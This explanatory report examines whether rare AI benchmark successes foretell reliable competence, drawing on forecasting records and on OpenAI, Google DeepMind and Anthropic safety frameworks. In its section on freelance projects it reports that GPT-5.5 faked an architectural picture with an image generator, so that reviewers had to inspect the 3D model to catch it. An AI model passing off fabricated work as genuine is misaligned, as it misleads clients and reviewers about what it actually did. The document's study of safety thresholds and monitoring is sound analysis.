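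This matches the model of equal steps in log-odds, since each additional nine of reliability multiplies the odds of success by about ten. Going from 5 to 80 percent multiplies the odds by 76. Going from 80 to 99.999 percent multiplies them by about 25,000, which would take 2.3 times as long if log-odds rose at a steady rate.

Driving is therefore a poor counterexample to the near-term claim as it stands. A car that completed 80 percent of its trips safely would meet the usual bar for reliable competence but be far too dangerous to sell, and most of the delay came after cars reached that level. Where one failure in a hundred is unacceptable, the wait after reliable competence can be longer than the wait before it. The wait may also differ between kinds of driving. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher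 than a decade ago, though regulation and costs also affect how fast companies replace drivers.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Recent data on OpenAI's researchers, who hand many of their tasks to coding agents, show a plateau. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge which tasks the agents completed, where it could find a clear outcome, and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents' unaided success rate on such tasks was therefore below 50 percent, even if they eventually completed every one.

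In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam counted only unaided successes in the underlying chart. He found that the agents succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their 80 percent time horizon was about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for January to July. If the horizon had doubled every four months, as it has on benchmarks, it would have grown from 15 minutes in January to about 42 in July.

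OpenAI describes the same months as progress, with success rates generally rising across several levels of difficulty. Both accounts can be true, because agents may have completed more tasks with some human help while the share they completed alone barely changed. Researchers also delegated longer and more high-level work as the agents improved. If the tasks in each time band became harder, agents could have improved even though their success rate stayed flat. Naam concedes that his comparison with benchmarks, where he expects GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon to be about 16 times longer, is not like for like.

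Six months is too short to call this a stall, and the tasks were never at the stage of rare success. But the result shows that benchmark horizons can be a poor predictor of how much work an agent completes unaided in a real workplace.

### Erdős problems and other open cases

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems for others to solve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that a database of AI attempts at them showed success rates of 1 to 2 percent, with most successes on the easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom drew their set of 68 from the open problems that Bloom, who maintains the standard catalogue, considered the most interesting and difficult.

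Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results from 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. When Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, the model solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
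|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score of 3 percent came from two problems that the model solves every time. Problems 1, 548 and 571 are more relevant to whether rare successes soon become reliable. Every solution to them cost more than the official test's $300 limit, so it would have counted as a failure there. But one success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, so success on these problems may not be rare. The model failed all 172 of its attempts across most of the other 63 problems, which suggests an average success rate below 2 percent on the problems it tried.

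Some of those failures may have come from the requirement to write the proof in Lean, which can be far more work than finding the argument. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A test by the project First Proof (2026) did not require Lean and used problems that mathematicians had already solved in 12 pages or fewer. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of 10 right, two more than OpenAI's entry in the previous round. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), got none.

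Adamczewski and Bloom report that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The rise from 3 percent may not reflect rapid progress, because OpenAI's attempts did not follow the benchmark's limits and AI companies have disclosed little about how many problems they tried or how much they spent.

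The published solutions also complicate any retest. Once a proof may have entered a model's training data, the benchmark's rules allow Epoch AI to drop that problem from comparisons. That would remove the problems GPT-6 Astra solved only some of the time. A fair test of the near-term claim needs a successor whose training data ends before September 2026 and many attempts at problems 1, 548 and 571 on the same budget.

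Claude Fable 5's 38 successful freelance projects are a second, larger live test of the claim that rare successes soon become reliable. The claim will have held for these projects if the model's successors complete them on at least 80 percent of attempts within two releases. FrontierCyber's elite tier, where no tested model has solved anything, tests whether a lack of successes means that reliable competence is not close. Models now succeed on Humanity's Last Exam too often for their successes to count as rare, but they are not reliable on it.

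### Why success stays rare

Errors that accumulate over a long task explain the failures at multiplication and probably much of the trouble with OpenAI's research tasks, where unaided success falls as tasks get longer. A rare success is most informative when such errors are the cause of failure, as with arithmetic in the scaling experiments. Accumulated errors do not explain the failures on freelance projects, where the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that took people longer. Models still cannot transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

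Models succeeded only on the easier freelance tasks. Scale Labs reports that the first successes clustered in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. A model that already does such jobs reliably may make no progress on architecture or 3D design from one release to the next. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems every time and never solved most of the others. In cases like these, as on the all-or-nothing test, existing successes are of little use for predicting when later models will solve new items.

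The disguised puzzles point to a different obstacle, which is that some tasks look unlike the training data. A tester can easily look for this problem with the kind of check Harding and Sharadin proposed, changing the names in a task while keeping the logic the same. If the success rate falls sharply, the earlier successes depended on familiar wording and should count for little in a forecast about unfamiliar work.

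The most widely cited cause is that nobody can check some kinds of work automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and mathematics supplies one. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a school mathematics test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. Five years later, OpenAI's models were solving open problems. Patel argues that in every field where developers can check answers and provide thousands of rounds of practice, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

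Freelance work has no such signal. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate on older models matched the human one. The judge then passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. People therefore accepted at most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed, so training on its verdicts would mostly reward work that clients reject. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an architectural picture, and reviewers had to open the 3D model to detect the fake.

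Checkability cannot be the whole explanation. Software can check a Blocksworld plan instantly, yet models solved few of the disguised puzzles until o1-preview. Lean can check any Erdős proof, yet most of the 68 problems remain open. There is still disagreement about how much harder messy work is than clean test tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of that gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. The freelance scores suggest that the lack of an automatic check slows progress less than Patel's argument implies. In log-odds, they rose by about 0.25 a month, and the best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a computer checks every answer, rose only slightly faster between July 2025 and March 2026.

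## Forecasts made while scores were near zero

A rare success is a useful warning only if people interpret it correctly at the time. Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of AI scores, including some for tests on which the best model then scored below 10 percent or had never succeeded.

### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had released. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per test. At the time, the best model scored 6.9 percent on MATH. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7 percent for June 2022 and just over 50 percent for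 June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much by 2025.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the score had already reached 50.3 percent by June 2022, three years early and far outside the range forecasters had considered likely. They forecast 57.1 percent on the MMLU exam questions, but the best model reached 68 percent. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video-recognition test. They forecast 70.4 percent on the fourth test, which measures whether models can recognise images altered to mislead them, but progress was somewhat slower.

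The 2022 forecasts for MATH missed partly because Google's Minerva model set the record on the day they came due. Had Google published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the 12.7 percent forecast would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the errors in the longer-range forecasts. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 50.3 percent in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast, so the group had given models about a one in four chance of scoring higher by 2026.

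Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might have made the MMLU miss look worse than it was. But he was about 90 percent sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Forecasts improved once models could solve half of the problems. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted scores for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the actual MATH score of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU, although they had an extra month of information. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, but Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two models already published at the time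 would have given 74.2 percent.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The probabilities below are those each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

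| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad question was the only one where forecasters had no AI success to go by, since no system had come close to a gold medal in 2022. Their forecasts were also furthest off on this question.

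Some superforecasters were slow to use results that were already public. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55 percent, although Minerva had scored 50.3 percent in June 2022. Steinhardt suggests that they either missed the result or ran out of time. AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

### Five tests in 2025

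Around the turn of 2025, 421 people forecast the best AI scores of the coming year in a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80 percent intervals that contained the result |
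|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert. Well-calibrated forecasters' 80 percent intervals should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and the survey's forecasts came close to that on most tests. The forecasts for MATH in 2021 were far worse.

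Cybench was the exception, and also the test closest to a dangerous skill. Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and found that many had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did that year. That rating depends on OpenAI's judgement as well as on what its models can do, so missing it is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than missing a test score.

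### FRI's expert panel

FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In November and December 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030.

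With only 15 problems, 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The problem set also changes over time, so later models may score lower on newer problems.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked for forecasts of the highest 80 percent time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The figure stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. After that, the forecasts could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

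The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months from its May value, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

### AISI's own forecasts

Evaluators made the same kind of error about tests they had designed themselves. When AISI shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7, the implied annual growth rose from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. By May, models had beaten the 4.7-month trend. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether this was "an isolated break" or the beginning of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security. By December it saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, The Jakarta Post reported.

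AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. It predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra did. That model came out five months after a model first completed The Last Ones. Engadget quoted AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

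The setup error that favoured the Astra models makes this failed prediction harder to judge, because AISI was presumably predicting results on the intended version of the range. Still, AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do, and the prediction was off by at least one release, since GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in 2026.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters sometimes expected too much. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88 percent and the result was 80.9 percent. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7 percent, and some forecasters argued that scores usually rise quickly to saturation once they enter the steep part of the curve. OpenAI later found broken items in the benchmark, which may have put 88 percent out of reach. Epoch AI doubted that flaws explained the shortfall, citing estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of the items were faulty.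 It also found that 87 percent of the items had each been solved by at least one model, though some of those solutions may have been memorised.

Forecasters also overreacted to success on FrontierMath. The best score jumped from 2 percent to about 25 percent when OpenAI announced o3. Impressed by the jump, Epoch AI's writer predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50 percent by the end of the year and considered 75 percent a reasonable forecast, but it reached 40.7 percent.

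The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Two of the people who wrote it, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their own forecasts later during 2025, as did the Metaculus community and several other forecasters, according to FutureSearch. In 2026, both moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Kokotajlo's revised date is still later than 2027, so he now expects the scenario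 to prove too fast. These revisions are changes of opinion, and nobody can yet check the forecasts against what happens.

The 2022 tournament also covered technologies other than AI, and forecasters were too optimistic about them. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These machines already worked in 2022, so a working demonstration did not guarantee rapid growth.

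### Whether a rare success improved the forecasts

If forecasters make good use of rare successes, their forecasts should be more accurate for tests with low scores than for tests with no successes. The table gives forecast and actual gains as changes in the odds of success, which makes tests with different starting scores comparable.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast increase in the odds | Actual increase |
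|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 to 2022 | 6.9% | 2.0-fold | 13.7-fold |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, forecast for 2026 | 6.7% (1 of 15) | 2.3-fold | 7-fold or more |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 6.0-fold | 3.5-fold |

On the two tests where scores started in the rare success range, forecasters expected the odds of success to roughly double. Based on the near-term claim, they would have expected the odds to rise about 8.7-fold per generation. Forecasters made smaller errors on tests where models already succeeded often, but this comparison mixes different people, tests and periods.

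FrontierMath allows a fairer comparison because the survey was already open when OpenAI announced o3's score. Seeing real success moved the median forecast from about 30 percent below the eventual result to about 10 percent above it. Epoch AI's tests later put o3 at only 18.7 percent, so a smaller reported jump in score might have produced an even better forecast.

Forecasts made before any successes were also poor. Superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last through 2026. On MATH, people who could see a model solve 1 problem in 14 still planned for slow progress. The record therefore better supports the claim that rare successes are informative than the claim that people respond to them properly.

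LiveCodeBench Pro suggests a better way to use rare successes, which is to count the problems that any current model has solved. According to a note below FRI's post on the survey, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems when FRI asked the question, and together they had solved three, or 20 percent. Predicting that the next model would solve all three would have come closer to GPT-5.2's 33 percent than the median expert did. The note also says that GPT-5.2 added only two problems to the total. If no model had solved those two before, GPT-5.2 must also have solved the earlier three. That would fit the near-term claim, though three problems are very little evidence.

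### Trend lines against expert judgement

In the 2022 tournament, two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of all the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the median weakly better than the no-change formula but no better than the trend formula. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits simple formulas. On MATH, the no-change formula would have predicted 6.9 percent for 2022, an even worse forecast than Hypermind's 12.7 percent.

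Forecasters also need past scores to draw a trend line, and a new test with a score near zero has few or none. One commenter on Steinhardt's first post suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. This method would have led forecasters to consider rapid progress on MATH, although the result depends on which older tests they choose.

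When a long data series exists, a forecast depends more on the period the trend is fitted to than on whether a formula or an expert makes it. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, METR's older doubling time of seven months, fitted to all the data since 2019, gives an 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year, exactly the median expert forecast. The faster doubling time of 4.2 months, fitted to recent data, gives 6 hours. The experts therefore did no worse than the longer trend, but the recent one would have shown them that progress was faster.

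Even recent trend lines have underestimated progress. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50 percent horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, starting from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR soon measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Within weeks of making forecasts in January, the researcher considered them much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the same researcher reviewed ten other predictions for the year five months early. One was that no AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal. It seemed wrong at first, but the result was ambiguous on a closer look.

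Forecasters' long-term views didn't predict their short-term accuracy either. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 were no more accurate on the five tests than those who expected it later (p = 0.39). FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-term risks.

### How many independent forecasts there are

Hundreds of people made these forecasts, but not independently. The tournament asked participants to persuade one another. Some cited Steinhardt's blog, and one took the Hypermind result as a warning "to not underestimate future progress!" At least one person forecast for both Hypermind and the tournament. Lifland forecast for Hypermind, helped write *AI 2027*, and commented on a draft of Epoch AI's analysis. FutureSearch found that, of the people it followed, almost all who updated in 2025 moved their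 date for AGI (artificial general intelligence) later, and all who updated between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The errors also share causes. Minerva alone accounts for the misses on MATH by Hypermind and by the tournament's superforecasters in their first round. Claude Mythos Preview came most of the way to FRI's forecast for the 80 percent horizon and helped break AISI's cyber trend. About half a dozen releases caused the large underestimates. Those are enough cases to suspect a consistent bias, but not enough to estimate its size for the next test.

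### Which questions people remember

People who retell this history usually choose MATH, which became famous partly because models improved on it so quickly. Forecasters overestimated progress on the altered-image test, which was in the same contest and had the same prize money. Few people would write a forecasting question about a test on which scores have stayed at zero for years, so the record includes few cases where forecasters could have overestimated progress.

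The least biased evidence comes from sets of questions that someone chose in advance and reported in full. Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey together contain nine tests. Forecasters underestimated progress on five of them, were about right on two and overestimated it on two. The results still lean towards underestimation, but much less than the famous cases do.

Questions can also disappear because a test changes. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked for the top scores on several tests before September 2026, but Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4 after Epoch AI replaced that test's problems in June. The best score had risen steeply by then, so the forecast may well have been another underestimate.

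## How developers and governments act on low success rates

Developers have to decide how heavily to guard a model before they know whether forecasts about it were right. Many write rules for that decision in advance, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published theirs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these rules also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's decisions are the best documented and have rested more on expert judgement than on any single success rate.

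### From "on the cusp" to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too, and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

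OpenAI runs automated tests first. It sets a score for each in advance, called an indicative threshold, but its framework gives no figures. If a model stays below these scores, a group of OpenAI leaders can conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. Otherwise the group weighs all the evidence, including tests by outside experts. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

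In June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology, although o3 was still below that level. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run programs. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

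OpenAI applied the label without a jump in scores. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It had the best score of any OpenAI model on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but was still below the median expert's 42 percent. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* also noted how similar the agent was to o3. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that several gains that each look minor can together bring a model to that level. This is sensible, because a company that waits for one large gain may judge every gain too small to act on. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary label.

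Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was already assuming new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical risk for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

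On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical label. By then the evidence went well beyond rare successes. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws. Because answers might have leaked, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for these tests or define how many systems count as "many".

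OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a release with added safeguards two days after the Critical label. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that a second model had reached Critical, at half the price per token of the model it replaced. The framework it cited was still the April 2025 version, in which OpenAI had said it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level.

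### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models often enough to have notice before one reached a Critical Capability Level, the minimum ability a model needs to play a role in severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold before each of these levels, meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the company's next full assessment. The size of the gap between the two, which the company calls its safety buffer, therefore depends on how fast the company expects models to improve.

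The threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, and its definition includes no success rate. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also reset the threshold after an alert if it judges the model is still far from the dangerous level. The 2026 version of its framework adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

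According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies defined a series of capability levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic therefore needed to prepare when there were signs that the next level was close, even if its current model was safe.

In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version that took effect in July kept the same structure. A worrying test result can still count as evidence in a Risk Report, but it no longer commits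 the company to a pause regardless of what its competitors do.

### What an inability argument has to show

AISI's template for an inability argument, by Goemans and colleagues, breaks the claim that a model cannot do serious cyber damage into smaller claims. The developer lists the ways someone could cause harm with the model, derives test tasks from each, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the overall claim. Even a rare verified success on one of these tasks weakens the argument, and the developer then has to show that the success does not matter.

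The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain shorter versions of this argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

OpenAI reports results on hacking challenges as pass@12, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. This makes rare successes visible, because a model that solved every challenge on 5 percent of attempts would score 46 percent. OpenAI's confidence intervals are less helpful because the company calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem. If every attempt failed, every resample fails too, so the interval has no width, although the true success rate may be well above zero. The company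 acknowledges that its intervals can be too narrow for success rates near 0 or 100 percent.

### The cost rule

If preparing early costs 1 unit and being unprepared costs 20, a developer should prepare when

chance of reliable competence before the next check × 20 > 1

which means when the chance exceeds 5 percent. A ratio of 20 could arise if safeguards cost $100 million and being without them adds a 1 percent chance of $200 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, or at the death or grave injury of thousands of people. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

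Responses that cost more need a higher chance to justify them. Rerunning a test with more attempts might cost 0.1 units, which is justified if the chance is above 0.5 percent. A long halt in training that costs 5 units needs a chance above 25 percent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face in July, so these figures overstate the delay and extra compute involved in acting on Astra's test results alone.

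A developer pays for the safeguards, but much of the damage from a missing safeguard falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore act too late. Competition makes this worse. When OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on capability, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

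OpenAI proposed basing those limits partly on perplexity, a smooth measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can improve while the success rate on a dangerous task is still zero. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

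### When flagships arrive two months apart

The chance in the cost rule depends on how long the developer will wait before testing again. Suppose a skill has a 30 percent chance of becoming reliable within a year, and the chance is the same each month until it does. The chance is then 16 percent over six months, 5.8 percent over two months and 2.9 percent over one month. With a threshold of 5 percent, a developer who tests every two or six months should prepare now, while one who tests every month could wait for the next result.

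Waiting for a test result before building safeguards works only if the safeguards can be ready immediately. If they take three months to build and the next test is two months away, the relevant period is five months, over which the chance is 14 percent. OpenAI restarted its largest training run three weeks after its warning about Astra, and it had begun strengthening its security before the warning.

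A developer can also convert the waiting time into a success rate. The table assumes that a new flagship model arrives every two months and that each one multiplies the odds of success by 8.7, enough to raise a 5 percent success rate to 80 percent in two releases.

| Time until the next check | Flagships released by then | Current success rate that would reach 80 percent by then | Attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success at that rate |
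|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 31% | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 5% | 59 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.6% | about 500 |

Ten failed attempts at a task offer almost no reassurance when the next check may be six months away. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports for European regulators at least every six months, and must revise them sooner if later training changes what a model can do. The requirement to revise sooner matters more than the six-month schedule, because three flagship models can appear in that time.

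The pace is the weak point of this calculation, since it ranged from 2.4-fold to 10.5-fold across difficulty levels in a single release on Irregular's FrontierCyber. Because the cost rule calls for action at a 5 percent chance, a developer should use a pace it considers fast but possible rather than the most likely one. At 10.5-fold per release, the figure in the last row falls to about 0.3 percent.

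### Should any verified success raise the alarm?

Some people argue that one verified success should be enough to act on, because too little time may remain after it. Research from RAND is one of the best examples of how short that time can be. In an earlier study, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder tasks in a set of hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI agents on the same challenges in April 2026, using models eight months newer. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with minimal human oversight.

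Part of the change came from letting the AI act on its own instead of advising a person, so agents might have done better than chatbot users even in 2025. The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about tests that measure only how much AI helps people. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution such risks require.

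Others worry about false alarms. If a developer acts whenever the chance of reliable competence is just above 5 percent, about 19 of 20 alarms will be false, even if acting on them is the right decision. After many false alarms, people may stop believing that it is. Staff who hear constant alarms tend to stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Unverified successes would make it much worse, because a grader's occasional mistakes are enough to set off alarms about a model that can't do any of the tasks.

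Safeguards also get in the way of useful work. Interviewees for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that safeguards often restrict benevolent uses of AI in biology. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

Some rare successes also do not become more reliable in the next release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most 3 of 10 runs. The agent failed the 15 virology questions among them. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio picked those ten because they suited the agent's new search abilities, and o3 may never have answered some of the virology questions correctly. The results suggest that a new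 ability helps most on questions that the earlier model failed for lack of it, and a success rate alone does not identify those questions.

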